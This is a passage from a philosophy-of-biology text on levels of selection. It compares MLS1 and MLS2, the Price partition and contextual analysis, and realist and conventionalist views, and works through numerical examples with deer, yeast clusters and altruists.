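In Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's translation, a group succeeds by leaving many particles. But when a honeybee queen leaves with half her workers to start a second nest, we say that the colony has reproduced, and a biologist might want to count colonies instead of bees. Clarke reports in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality* that many experts now say the mathematical accounting of evolution can be done at any level. It is less clear that this holds when we count whole colonies.

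### Counting particles and counting collectives

John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler separated the two ways of counting in 1988. At the time, some biologists were studying altruism in groups of living animals, while palaeontologists were studying why some kinds of species last longer or split more often than others. Both talked about selection above the organism, but with different aims and data.

In multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), we ask how group membership affects the fitness of individuals. A collective's fitness is the total or average number of particles that its members leave, which is how Godfrey-Smith measures a group's output. The trait we want to explain, such as altruism, belongs to the particles.

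Multilevel selection 2 (MLS2) concerns how different kinds of collective become more or less common because some die out and others found new collectives. A collective's fitness is the number of daughter collectives it leaves, whatever their size. The trait under selection is a property of the collective, such as a species' large geographic range.

Damuth and Heisler regarded MLS1 and MLS2 as two aspects of every case of multilevel selection, not as separate kinds of case. They thought that MLS1 usually suits groups of living animals and that MLS2 suits species. They wrote that biologists who had not distinguished the aims of MLS1 and MLS2 had caused "needless controversy" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

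### A case where the counts disagree

Suppose collective X has 12 particles, all of type A, and collective Y has 12, all of type B. X leaves 12 particles, which stay together in one daughter collective. Y leaves 8, which form four daughter collectives of two. Both parents then die.

X is fitter by MLS1 (12 particles against 8), and Y is fitter by MLS2 (four daughters against one). In the next generation, A's make up 60% of the particles, but only 20% of the collectives are of X's kind. These figures are compatible because the first counts particles and the second counts collectives.

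Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's parameters include the number of particles a collective produces, but not the number of daughter collectives. The particle output, π, is 12 for X and 8 for Y, and φ, the share of A's in that output, is 1 for X and 0 for Y. Y's values would be the same if its 8 particles had stayed in one collective or had each gone off alone, so we can't work out the number of daughters from π and φ. The individual-level parameters don't help either, because they contain the same information.

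No group in their model has a daughter group, because the offspring of all the groups mix before new groups form. A pluralist who wants to extend the equivalence to MLS2 therefore needs a further argument.

### Waiting for the daughters to grow

We can get such an argument by counting over a longer period. Suppose each collective lives in a patch with enough food for 12 particles. New collectives grow until their patch is full and then reproduce as their parents did.

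| | X's line | Y's line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parents | 1 collective, 12 particles | 1 collective, 12 particles |
| Just after reproduction | 1 collective, 12 particles | 4 collectives, 8 particles |
| When the patches are full | 1 collective, 12 particles | 4 collectives, 48 particles |
| One full cycle later | 1 collective, 12 particles | 16 collectives, 192 particles |

From one full patch to the next, Y's line multiplies by four and X's line stays the same size, whether we count particles or collectives. The two counts differ only if we stop just after reproduction.

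A particle-level description can explain the difference if it records the size of the collective each particle starts in. By the time the patches fill up, a particle that starts in a full collective has one descendant on average, counting itself if it survives, and a particle that starts in a collective of two has six. X's line therefore has 12 × 1 = 12 particles and Y's has 8 × 6 = 48. The description also gives the number of daughters, because 8 particles in collectives of two make four collectives.

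This again follows Waters's method, treating the size of the collective as part of the particle's environment. It takes more work, because the biologist has to follow the particles for longer and divide their environments more finely, and she will probably learn which environments matter by watching collectives split. But the example shows that a particle-level description can sometimes capture a difference in the number of daughter collectives.

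*Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation* (Bourrat 2023) makes a more general case than a single example can. Bourrat starts from an equation for MLS2 and argues that it contains the equation for MLS1, provided that a collective depends entirely on the particles that make it up. He thinks this dependence requires a fixed relation between fitness at the two levels. He concludes that MLS1 and MLS2 are not two kinds of process.

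### Okasha's three stages

Samir Okasha had argued that they are. His main evidence is evolutionary transitions, in which individuals join together and become parts of a new kind of individual. Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms in this way, and solitary insects gave rise to colonies. The biologist Michod, in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, says such transitions have happened dozens of times.

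Okasha proposed in 2006 that a transition passes from MLS1 to MLS2. Bourrat, in *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, summarizes the stages like this:

1. Particles begin to gather and cooperate. A collective's fitness is simply the average fitness of its particles, so selection is MLS1.
2. Collectives have a fitness of their own, but it is still proportional to the average fitness of their particles. Either framework can describe this stage.
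3. The fitness of a collective is no longer proportional to that of its particles, and we can't express one in terms of the other. Selection among collectives is now MLS2.

Okasha holds that MLS1 and MLS2 are different causal processes, and that by the end of an evolutionary transition only MLS2 accurately describes selection among collectives. If he is right, the choice of description is no longer a matter of convention once bodies exist.

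Damuth and Heisler distinguish MLS1 from MLS2 by how fitness is counted and by whether the traits under selection belong to particles (MLS1) or collectives (MLS2). Bourrat allows that MLS2 might really be a different process if we include the difference in traits. He denies only that counting fitness in two ways is enough to make two processes.

### Sex and the length of a generation

Okasha used sexual reproduction as his example of selection among species. Suppose every female in a population has four young. An asexual female has four daughters, while a sexual female has two daughters and two sons. After three generations, the asexual female has 64 great-granddaughters and the sexual female has 8 in the female line. Selection among organisms therefore seems to favour asexuality. But sexual species can adapt faster when conditions change, so selection among species seems to favour sex.

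Elisabeth Vrba had proposed in 1989 that opposition of this kind is the test of true selection among species. If selection among species can work against selection among organisms, it can't be just a by-product of the latter. Okasha thought that the case of sex met this test.

Bourrat objects that the comparison changes two things at once. It measures the fitness of organisms over one generation and the fitness of species over perhaps millions of years, during which the climate, the parasites and the food supply may all change. If we hold the period fixed, he expects the conflict to disappear:

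| | Over one generation of organisms | Over millions of years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisms | Asexual ones do better | Sexual ones do better |
| Species | Asexual ones do better | Sexual ones do better |

He thinks the simplest explanation is a single process that changes direction over time. He admits that nobody could measure every entry in the table, because we can't follow organisms' descendants for millions of years or see species multiply in a single season. So he would keep MLS2 as a practical tool.

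This is a good objection to Okasha's use of the test, but it doesn't show that only one process is at work, since two processes can act in the same direction. Bourrat himself says that Vrba's test is inconclusive when they do, and he appeals to simplicity instead.

*Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures* (2015) makes the stronger claim that, once we compare individuals and collectives over the same period and in the same environment, the selection of collectives is a by-product of selection among individuals. The parasitic wasps are a difficulty for this claim, because one type of mother did better within mixed broods and another did better when whole broods were compared. Both comparisons cover the same generation of the same wasps, so a difference in timing can't explain the different results. The argument from time works best against cases of MLS2 in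 which collectives live much longer than their particles.

### Can fitness at one level vary independently of the other?

Bourrat's second argument, which does not depend on a mismatch in timing, is directed at Okasha's reply to the worry about supervenience. Okasha replies that a collective's fitness need not depend on the fitness of its particles. For example, a human being's fitness does not seem to depend on how many cells the person has.

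Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, answers that fitness means long-run success. A large man has more cells than a small one, but in the long run his cells can leave many descendants only if he has descendants, because a single body can't grow without limit. If particle fitness and collective fitness were fully independent, one type of particle could take over a population while the collectives it formed died out. That is impossible if the size of a collective is limited. The table of X and Y illustrates this limit, since X's early lead in particles ended when its patch was full.

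The argument fails without the limit. Suppose X's line never splits but grows fivefold in each cycle, while Y's line continues as before. After three cycles, X's line is one collective of 1,500 particles, and Y's is 64 collectives with 768 particles in total. X's line will have more particles but fewer collectives than Y's for as long as this growth continues.

Bourrat accepts the exception in a footnote and gives species as the example, because a species has no fixed limit on how many members it can have. The concession is larger than a footnote suggests, because species are the standard example of MLS2, and for them he has to rely on the argument from time.

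Where size is limited, the argument also gives no reason to treat the particle count as the real measure of success. Y's line ends up with more particles because its collectives split into four. If long-run success is the same on both counts, a biologist may use either. Bourrat leans towards saying that the difference between MLS1 and MLS2 is a matter of convention in such cases, and that the two measures sometimes refer to different environments.

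He still wants to make sense of selection differing between levels, so he proposes a weaker kind of independence. It requires only that we could change the strength of selection at one level without changing it at the other, while collectives still depend on their particles. He divides a particle's trait into the value it would have alone and its companions' contribution, and measures how steeply reproduction (relative to the average) rises with each part.

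In his example of two collectives with two particles each, the strength of selection is 0.6 on the particles' own values and 1 on the companions' contribution. He then lowers one particle's own value by 1 and keeps everything else the same, including the number of offspring. The strength of selection on the particles' own values falls to 0.3, while the strength on the companions' contribution stays at 1, so selection passes his test.

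It passes rather easily, because he calculates the figure of 1 from the companions' contributions and the numbers of offspring, and he changed neither. If we instead give the same particle three offspring instead of two, both strengths change, to 0.44 and 1.33. Bourrat argues that we should intervene on traits because traits cause reproduction. That is reasonable, but it shows only that two parts of a trait can vary separately, which is less than Okasha wanted to show about two kinds of fitness.

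### What happens to the fitness of a cell

Multicellular organisms are the best test of these arguments, because they began as groups of cells and now seem to be individuals. Michod studied this transition with models inspired by *Volvox*, a green alga in which some cells keep the colony afloat and others produce new colonies.

As Bourrat describes the models, a cell's fitness is its survival multiplied by its reproduction, and a group's fitness is the sum of its cells' contributions to survival multiplied by the sum of their contributions to reproduction. Suppose an unspecialized cell scores 0.4 on each. Its fitness is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and a group of two such cells has a fitness of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If one cell specializes completely in survival (1 and 0) and the other in reproduction (0 and 1), each cell has a fitness of zero, but the group's fitness rises to 1 × 1 = 1. Michod described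 this as a transfer of fitness from the cells to the group.

Bourrat thinks this confuses a cell's own survival and reproduction with what it does for the group's. The floating cells reproduce, since they divide as a young *Volvox* grows, and the reproductive cells survive, since a dead cell can't found a colony. Either kind of cell would leave no descendants if it had to live alone, but it doesn't live alone. A person would also have left no descendants if nobody had fed them as a baby, and we don't conclude that their fitness is zero.

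Michod's more recent work avoids this objection by making the comparison explicit. A cell's counterfactual fitness is the fitness it would have if it left the group. During a transition, the fitness of cells in the group can stay high while their counterfactual fitness falls towards zero, and the gap between the two measures how far the transition has gone. *From Fitness-Centered to Trait-Centered Explanations in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* also tries to reconcile the two sides by pointing out that they use different conceptions of fitness.

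Counterfactual fitness also handles the example of Williams's fast deer, which would be just as fast outside the herd. Michod calls such a herd a pseudo-group. The standard division of selection into between-group and within-group parts doesn't distinguish pseudo-groups from real ones.

To turn this into a measure of selection, Michod and his colleague Deborah Shelton assume that only group selection can lower counterfactual fitness, at least in models without random drift and certain complications in how genes act. Even with those restrictions, the assumption seems too strong. A cell that stops making a costly enzyme and lives on what its neighbours release will outgrow them inside the group, but it would starve on its own. In that case, selection within the group has lowered the cell's counterfactual fitness. The measure is probably more reliable for showing how dependent cells have become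 than for showing what made them dependent.

### Yeast that evolved into clusters

In an experiment published in 2012, William Ratcliff and his colleagues started a transition of this kind in the laboratory. They grew ten populations of single-celled brewer's yeast in shaken tubes. Once a day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes (later they spun them briefly in a centrifuge instead) and moved only the lowest hundredth of the liquid to fresh medium. Yeast that sank quickly therefore had the most descendants. Within 60 days, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. The cells in each cluster descended from one cell and had stayed attached after dividing. A cluster reproduced when a branch broke off.

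As the clusters grew larger over the generations, more of their cells died early. Ratcliff's team suggested that dead cells act as weak points where branches can break off, so a cluster produces more, smaller daughters. Small clusters grow faster because fewer of their cells are in the middle, away from the food.

If this is right, the yeast resembles X and Y. A cluster with more dying cells leaves fewer cells at first but more daughter clusters, and over several rounds of growth it may leave more of both. This would fit Bourrat's claim that the two kinds of fitness go together in the long run when the size of a collective is limited.

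The deaths might instead have been a side effect of waste building up in large clusters. To check this, Ratcliff and two colleagues restored the gene whose loss had made the cells stick together, which turned the clusters back into single cells. They reported in 2016 that these cells died at about the same rate as before, which counts against the waste explanation. The experiment comes close to measuring Michod's counterfactual fitness directly, because it compares the same kind of cell inside and outside its group. It shows that the tendency to die lowered the cells' fitness even when they lived alone, but not that this tendency had spread because it helped clusters to multiply.

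There were no clusters on the first day of the experiment, but by the sixtieth day there were clusters with parents and offspring. A biologist can describe the later populations by counting cells and recording the clusters they live in, or by counting the clusters themselves. So even if MLS2 is not a new process, it becomes available as a description only when collectives begin to reproduce, and the experiment shows that this can happen at a particular point in a population's history.

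## Two ways of dividing evolutionary change between levels

When yeast evolve into clusters, a biologist may want to know how much of the change came from selection among clusters and how much from selection among the cells inside them. Two statistical methods, the Price partition and contextual analysis, seem to answer such questions. Each splits the total change into a part for individuals and a part for groups, but the two methods often split it differently. Both measure a group's fitness by the number of individuals it produces, so they apply to MLS1 and not to MLS2.

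### Covariance and regression

Suppose 200 deer live in two herds of 100. In one herd 80% of the deer are fast, and in the other 20% are, so half of all the deer are fast. Each deer has a score, *z*, which is 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow. The average of *z* is the share of fast deer, 0.5. Each deer leaves some number of young, *w*, and the young always have their parent's score.

The covariance of *w* and *z* measures how much they vary together. For each deer, we multiply the difference between its *z* and the average *z* by the difference between its *w* and the average *w*, and then we average the products. The covariance is positive if fast deer tend to leave more young and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The variance of *z* is the covariance of *z* with itself, which is 0.25 here.

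A regression finds the straight line that best predicts *w* from *z*. The slope is the difference in young between a fast deer and a slow one, and the covariance equals this slope times the variance of *z*. If we use two predictors of *w* at once, each has its own slope, which measures how much difference that predictor makes when we hold the other fixed.

In 1970 George Price published an equation for evolutionary change. When offspring take after their parents exactly, it reduces to

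change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, warns that this equation is statistical, not causal. The covariance would be just as high if speed had no effect on fitness and fast deer happened to have better eyesight.

### The two formulas

Two years later Price showed that in a population divided into groups, the covariance splits into two parts:

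Cov(*w*, *z*) = average covariance within herds + Cov(*W*, *Z*)

Here *Z* is the share of fast deer in a herd and *W* is the herd's average fitness. Price, Hamilton and Michael Wade all took the within-herd part to be individual selection and the between-herd part to be group selection. This looks reasonable, because the between-herd part is zero if all herds have the same average fitness, and the within-herd part is zero if fast and slow deer are equally fit inside every herd.

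Heisler and Damuth borrowed contextual analysis from the social sciences in 1987. It treats the make-up of a deer's herd as if it were another trait of the deer, and uses both traits to predict fitness:

*w* = constant + β₁*z* + β₂*Z* + error

β₁ is the advantage of being fast in a given herd, and β₂ is the effect of the herd's make-up on a deer of given speed. (These have nothing to do with the βᵢ of the translation equations.) The covariance then splits like this:

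Cov(*w*, *z*) = β₁Var(*z*) + β₂Var(*Z*)

The first term is supposed to be individual selection and the second group selection. With either method, dividing both parts by average fitness gives the actual change in the share of fast deer. This doesn't affect their relative sizes, so the figures below are the ones before division.

### Deer that escape on their own

Suppose wolves hunt both herds and a deer's chances depend only on its own speed. In both herds, fast deer leave 0.9 young on average and slow deer leave 0.2. The covariance is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. Average fitness is 0.55, so the share of fast deer rises by 0.175/0.55, from 50% to about 82%.

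The variance of *z* inside each herd is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which makes the covariance within herds 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.112. The mostly fast herd leaves 0.76 young per deer and the mostly slow herd leaves 0.34. Each figure is 0.21 from the overall average, and each herd's share of fast deer is 0.3 from the average share, so the covariance between herds is 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.063. The Price partition therefore assigns 36% of the change to group selection.

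Contextual analysis assigns none of it to group selection. Once we know a deer's speed, knowing its herd doesn't improve our prediction, so β₂ is zero and the first term accounts for the whole 0.175.

The Price partition seems wrong here, because a slow deer would gain nothing by moving to the faster herd, which is just like Williams's herd of fast deer. In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), Okasha calls this kind of fitness difference a cross-level by-product, meaning that it appears at one level but results from selection at another.

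Okasha points out that the mathematics of the Price partition works just as well for groups that an investigator has made up. If we drew a line across a map of 200 solitary deer, with 100 on each side, and 80 of the fast ones happened to be on one side, the method would again assign 36% of the change to group selection.

Sober and David Sloan Wilson can avoid this result because they define a group by its members' effects on one another's fitness. These deer don't affect one another's fitness, so there are no groups to compare for speed. Okasha agrees that this definition brings the Price partition much closer to contextual analysis, but he shows that the two methods can still give different results when the groups meet it.

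### Deer that share a fixed pasture

Now remove the wolves and give each herd its own pasture, with enough grass for 100 young. The fast deer reach the best grass first. A deer's fitness is *w* = 1 + 0.4(*z* − *Z*), which gives these figures:

| | Herd with 80% fast | Herd with 20% fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young per fast deer | 1.08 | 1.32 |
| Young per slow deer | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Average for the herd | 1 | 1 |

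Biologists call this soft selection. Members of a group compete for shares of its output, but every group has the same output. The share of fast deer rises from 50% to 56.4%, and since average fitness is 1, the covariance equals this increase, 0.064.

The two herds do equally well, so the Price partition assigns all of the change to individual selection. Under contextual analysis, individual selection contributes 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 and group selection contributes −0.4 × 0.09 = −0.036, so there is group selection against speed.

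This time contextual analysis seems to be wrong, because we normally think that selection among herds requires some herds to do better than others, and these two both leave exactly 100 young. But its figure of −0.4 reflects a real effect of having fast rivals. A fast deer that moved from the mostly fast herd to the other would have fewer of them, and would leave about 1.32 young instead of 1.08.

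Charles Goodnight, a biologist who uses contextual analysis, defended its result in 2015. According to Krupp, he argued that group selection must be acting because something has to cancel the effect of individual selection on the herds. If only a deer's own speed mattered, the mostly fast herd would average 0.24 more young per deer than the other. Krupp replies that limited resources already explain why the groups come out equal. This seems right about the pasture, because the grass runs out in each herd regardless of what happens in the other, so the herds don't need to compete with each other to come out equal.

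### The disputed term

A little algebra shows that the methods disagree about only one quantity. In terms of the regression slopes, they divide the covariance like this:

| | Individual selection | Group selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price partition | β₁[Var(*z*) − Var(*Z*)] | (β₁ + β₂)Var(*Z*) |
| Contextual analysis | β₁Var(*z*) | β₂Var(*Z*) |
| Deer with wolves, Price | 0.112 | 0.063 |
| Deer with wolves, contextual | 0.175 | 0 |
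| Deer with a fixed pasture, Price | 0.064 | 0 |
| Deer with a fixed pasture, contextual | 0.1 | −0.036 |

The difference is always β₁Var(*Z*), the advantage of being fast within a herd multiplied by the variance between herds in the share of fast deer. This term depends both on a difference between herds, which is why the Price partition counts it as group selection, and on the advantage of individual speed, which is why contextual analysis counts it as individual selection.

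The methods agree if this term is zero, which happens when the groups are all alike or when no type has an advantage within them. Fair transmission of alleles is an example of the second case if we treat a genotype as a group of two alleles, because a person with both S and A passes on equal numbers of copies of each. Both methods then assign all the selection on the sickle-cell allele to the person and none to the allele. Sober and Wilson accept this conclusion, but a genic selectionist would not.

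### Okasha's doubts

In his 2004 paper on contextual analysis, Okasha called the choice between that method and the Price partition in cases of soft selection "a tricky question", but he favored contextual analysis. In his example of five groups of ten organisms, small organisms fall from 50% to 29% of the population although every group leaves 20 offspring. The Price partition assigns the whole change of −0.21 to individuals. Contextual analysis divides it into −0.35 for individuals and +0.14 for groups, because any organism does better among small companions.

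His main argument was that biologists already use partial regression to separate the effects of correlated traits. If long-legged deer also have long necks, selection for long legs will lengthen necks, and nobody wants to count that as selection for long necks. An individual's trait and its group's average are correlated in the same way. He also thought that Sober and Wilson's definition of a group should lead them to prefer contextual analysis. They had called contextual analysis superior in a footnote to *Unto Others*, but they told Okasha that there is no group selection in the soft-selection case.

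Okasha explained how there could be group selection without differences in group fitness by arguing that only MLS2 clearly requires such differences. He thought it was open to dispute whether MLS1 requires them too. He admitted that no argument could be decisive, because either side can stipulate what it means by "group selection".

In *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (2004), Okasha was less favourable to contextual analysis. He compared it with the Price partition and with a third technique, which uses the average trait of an individual's neighbours instead of that of its whole group, and found none of the three wholly satisfactory. By 2006 he thought that the Price partition, unlike contextual analysis, gave the right answer about soft selection, but he doubted that any single way of dividing the change would identify the causes in every case.

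An example about alleles, also from Okasha, gives good reason for this doubt. Suppose an organism with two A alleles passes on 16 gene copies, one with an A and a B passes on 12, and one with two B's passes on 8. In the mixed organism, A gets 8 of the 12 copies and B gets 4. An A therefore leaves 8 copies whatever its partner is, and a B leaves 4. Because the partner makes no difference, contextual analysis attributes all the change to selection among alleles. But A makes its organism more productive, and it also gets more than half of what a mixed organism passes on. These two effects cancel, because an A gets half of 16 copies when paired with another A and two thirds of 12 when paired with a B.

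These fitnesses have the same pattern as those of the deer with wolves, where the herd made no difference to a deer of a given speed. Contextual analysis finds no selection on the collective in either case, which is right only for the herds, while the Price partition finds some in both, which is right only for the organisms. Because the pattern is the same, no formula that uses only the fitness of each particle in each kind of group could be right about both cases.

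### A richer regression

In *Generalizing Contextual Analysis*, Bourrat (2016) says both methods fail under soft selection. He thinks the Price partition gets the intuitive answer for the wrong reason, because a covariance of zero between groups could also mean that two opposite effects have cancelled.

Bourrat objects to contextual analysis with an example of two groups that have the same average colour but different mixtures of particles. A black particle leaves 4 offspring in one group and 5 in the other, while a white one leaves 2 and 1. Contextual analysis cannot explain the difference, because a black particle's own colour and its group's average colour are the same in both groups. He instead proposes a hierarchical linear model, which adds a factor that can vary from group to group. Social scientists use such models when, for example, a school affects its pupils' results in ways that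 the pupils' average characteristics don't explain.

This is a good reason not to assume that only a group's average matters. But it doesn't help with the pasture example, because in a population with only two types the average determines the mixture. The simpler version of Bourrat's model, which he uses for soft selection, also can't explain his own example. It adds the same amount to the fitness of every particle in a group, so it can't raise the fitness of black particles from 4 to 5 while lowering that of white ones from 2 to 1. He would need his more complex version, in which the effect of a particle's colour can differ between groups.

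### Causal graphs

In 2016 Okasha approached the problem with causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. He proposed that selection is at the individual level if an arrow runs from the trait to an individual's fitness, and at the group level if the arrow runs to the group's fitness, which then affects the fitness of its members.

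For the deer with wolves, the graph has an arrow from each deer's speed to its own fitness. For the deer on the pasture, it also has arrows from each deer's speed to the fitness of its companions, since a fast deer takes grass from them. Neither graph has an arrow to the fitness of the herd as a whole, so both are cases of individual selection. In the example with A and B, the graph has arrows to both the alleles' shares and the organism's output, so selection acts at both levels. Unlike either formula, this method gives the intuitive answer in all three cases.

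Krupp developed the proposal further in 2024. He doubts that a group average can be a cause, since it is just the sum of the members' traits divided by their number. He also explains where contextual analysis goes wrong in soft selection between pairs of alleles. If we know a pair's average and one allele's trait, we can work out the other allele's trait. So when contextual analysis holds one allele's trait fixed and varies the average, it is varying the partner's trait, and the apparent group effect is the partner's effect.

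Krupp therefore replaces averages with the traits and fitness of a "vehicle", something that binds the fates of its parts together. He compares it to a ship, on which some sailors may eat better than others, but all get home if the ship does and drown if it sinks. A vehicle needn't be complex, and a mass of identical cells could be one.

The test is demanding because it requires knowing how the altruists' help affects fitness. In the earlier example of two groups of altruists and selfish individuals, everyone in group A left two more young than the same type did in group B. If the altruists feed their neighbours' young one at a time, every arrow leads to some individual's fitness, and Krupp would call this individual selection, although Sober and Wilson would call it group selection. If the altruists instead keep a shared nest dry, and a flood in group B costs everyone there two young, the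 help reaches each animal through what happens to the nest, which is much closer to Krupp's ship. The table of fitnesses is the same in both cases, so a biologist would have to watch the animals to find out which is true.

A graph can't replace that work, because the biologist has to put her causal assumptions into it before she can read off a level. She also can't get whichever level she likes by leaving variables out, because the usual rules for these graphs require her to include any common cause of the variables in them. If she omitted the organism's survival, for example, an allele that helps its carrier find food would have an arrow straight to its own number of copies. But survival affects the number of copies of both alleles in a pair, so she has to include it.

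### When there is no right share

A causal graph shows which levels are involved, but not how much of the change belongs to each. For the altruists, the covariance between altruism and fitness is 0.05. The Price partition divides it into −0.16 for individuals and +0.21 for groups, and contextual analysis divides it into −0.25 and +0.30. The amounts differ, but under both methods individual selection opposed altruism and group selection favoured it more strongly.

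Krupp quotes the theorist Steven Frank, who wrote in 1998 that because there are always other ways to divide a total, "choice is partly a matter of taste". This seems right about the amounts assigned to each level, and it would remain right even if we knew all the causes. Suppose only a mostly fast herd can reach a distant pasture before winter, and only its fast members arrive strong enough to benefit. A fast deer in that herd leaves 2 young, and every other deer in either herd leaves 1. The covariance is 0.2. The Price partition assigns 0.12 of it to groups, more than half, while contextual analysis assigns them 0.075, less than half.

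An experiment could confirm that speed and herd both matter here, but it could not determine what fraction of the effect to credit to each, just as no measurement could determine how much of a rectangle's area is due to its length and how much to its width. Any such fraction depends on a rule for dividing the joint effect, and we choose that rule by convention.

It doesn't follow that the existence of group selection is a convention too. The methods disagree about whether it occurs in the pasture with a fixed supply of grass because they address different questions of fact. One is whether the make-up of a herd affects how well a given deer does, and the other is whether some herds leave more young than others. With wolves, the answer to the first is no and the answer to the second is yes, while the fixed pasture reverses both answers. People can disagree about which question the phrase "group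 selection" should refer to without changing the answer to either. In the case of the altruists, both answers are yes, so a conventionalist who denies that there was any fact about selection among those groups needs an argument that doesn't rest on the choice between these two formulas.

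## Whether pluralism and realism about levels can both be held

Sterelny and Kitcher compared their pluralism, which did not rest on rival formulas for dividing up change, to conventionalism about the geometry of space. Conventionalists hold that more than one geometry can describe the same physical world and that no observation could tell us which is true. If the comparison holds, asking whether selection really acted on groups is like asking whether space really has the Euclidean geometry taught at school, and a pluralist cannot be a realist about levels.

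### A world of shrinking rulers

The best-known argument for geometric conventionalism comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. In a flat version of his example, people live on a disc with a radius of 10 metres. As people and objects move away from the centre, they all shrink by the same proportion. A ruler that is one centimetre long at the centre is three quarters of a centimetre long 5 metres out, and at the edge it would shrink to nothing.

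The inhabitants measure a circle centred on the disc's centre and 5 metres from it. They lay the ruler down about 549 times from the centre to the circle and about 4,189 times around it. The circumference is therefore 3.81 times the diameter, not 3.14 times. One physicist concludes that space on the disc is not Euclidean. Another says that it is Euclidean but that rulers shrink. They agree about every possible measurement, and Poincaré thought that people in this position can only choose the more convenient geometry.

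Sober replied to the comparison with geometry in *Realism, Conventionalism, and Causal Decomposition in Units of Selection* (2011). He argued that rival geometers mean the same thing by "Euclidean", so they disagree about the same alternatives. The two sides in the dispute over levels define "individual selection" and "genic selection" differently, so what seem to be two accounts of one fact may describe different facts.

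### Two meanings of "individual selection"

Sober sets out the difference as a translation table. A believer in multilevel selection uses "group selection" for variation in fitness between groups, "individual selection" for variation between organisms in the same group, and "genic selection" for variation between genes in the same organism. The other side uses "individual selection" for variation in fitness between organisms anywhere in the population, and "genic selection" for variation between genes anywhere in the population. Their individual selection therefore includes the multilevel theorist's individual and group selection, and their genic selection includes all three of the multilevel theorist's categories.

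In the first example of altruists and selfish individuals, altruists left fewer young than their selfish neighbours in both groups but more on average across the population. It is therefore true both that individual selection opposed altruism in the narrow sense and that it favoured altruism in the wide sense. Similarly, if fast deer pass on their alleles fairly, there is no genic selection for speed in the narrow sense but plenty in the wide sense.

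The table also helps explain why selection can so often be described at the gene level. If selection changes the frequency of an allele, copies of that allele must have differed in average success from copies of its rivals. So genic selection in the wide sense has occurred by definition, whether or not groups mattered.

This distinction answers anyone who says that altruism evolved by individual selection *and therefore* not by group selection, because the first phrase uses the wide sense and the second the narrow one. The choice between the two senses is itself a convention, as a conventionalist might reply, but only in the way that any word could have had a different meaning. Once we have fixed the sense, we can find out whether the statement is true by counting offspring.

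The table does not show which of the quantities reflect causes, so disagreements about causes remain after translation. To exclude Williams's herds of deer, Sober still needs his requirement that the members of a group affect one another's fitness, and Krupp would also require a vehicle.

The contrast with geometry may also be less sharp than Sober suggests. One physicist could use "one centimetre" for the length of the ruler wherever it is, and the other for that length corrected for distance from the centre. A table could then translate their claims too, and geometry would also involve a choice of words. A better reason to distrust the comparison is that nobody on the disc can detect the shrinking, whereas biologists can observe everything that both vocabularies describe, such as how many young an altruist leaves in each group.

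### Two explanations of one change

Sober is a realist, but he accepts explanatory pluralism, the view that one event can have several true explanations. In his example, we can explain the spread of altruism both by saying that group selection for it outweighed individual selection against it and by saying that altruists met each other often enough, relative to the ratio of cost to benefit.

An invented case makes it possible to compare the two explanations. Animals live in pairs and leave 2 young each by default. An altruist gives up *c* = 1 of its own young and gives its partner *b* = 3 extra. On average, altruists beat selfish individuals by

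*b* × (an altruist's chance of an altruistic partner − a selfish individual's chance of one) − *c*

So altruism spreads if the difference between the two chances is greater than *c*/*b*, which is one third here. If half of the animals are altruists, the result depends on how they pair up:

| | Random pairs | Clustered pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs with two, one and no altruists, out of 100 | 25, 50, 25 | 40, 20, 40 |
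| An altruist's chance of an altruistic partner | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A selfish individual's chance of one | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Difference (has to exceed 1/3) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Individual selection, by the Price partition | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Group selection, by the Price partition | +0.25 | +0.4 |
| Altruists' share in the next generation | 42% | 57% |

The two explanations agree in both columns. If the difference in chances were exactly one third, the two parts of the Price partition would cancel. In this model, "group selection outweighs individual selection" and "altruists meet altruists often enough" are true in exactly the same circumstances.

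The two explanations still provide different information. The first shows that altruists lose within every mixed pair, where the altruist leaves 1 young and its partner leaves 5. The second shows how much clustering altruism needs, and the same reasoning works on Godfrey-Smith's grid, where there are no separate groups to compare. Since the explanations do not contradict each other, a realist can accept both.

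### Three questions a realist can answer

The first explanation assumes that we can compare the strength of selection at two levels. Sober separates three questions that a person might be a realist or a conventionalist about:

1. Is selection occurring at a given level?
2. If it is occurring at two levels, at which is it stronger?
3. By how much?

Realism about a later question requires realism about the earlier ones. If there is a fact about how much stronger group selection is than individual selection, there must be a fact about which is stronger, and there can't be a fact about that unless both occur. The reverse is not true, so someone can hold that selection really acts on both individuals and groups, but that any figure for their relative strength depends on a convention.

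The clustered pairs are a case of this kind. Group selection is twice as strong as individual selection under the Price partition (+0.4 against −0.2), but only a fifth stronger under contextual analysis (+1.2 against −1). The third question therefore has two answers, and nothing in the animals' behaviour favours one over the other.

The second question has one answer here, because group selection is stronger on either method. Both methods divide the same positive total, so if they agree that one part is positive and the other negative, the positive part must be larger. So when selection at two levels pulls in opposite directions, we can know which is stronger without a correct measure of either. When it pulls in the same direction, as with the distant pasture, the methods may disagree about the second question too.

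### Boucher's argument that one must choose

Robert Wilson introduced two terms in 2003 that make the question easier to state. Unit pluralism is the view that selection in nature acts on several kinds of unit, such as genes, organisms and groups. Model pluralism is the view that several models, each with a different unit, can be true of the same process.

Sober and David Sloan Wilson accept both pluralism and realism about levels of selection. They wrote in 2002 that the choice between two equivalent models of a trait's evolution is a matter of convention, but that whether group selection took place is a matter of fact. Boucher (2020), in *Pluralism, realism and the units of selection*, argues that they, like everyone else, must choose between pluralism and realism, though he does not say in that paper which to choose.

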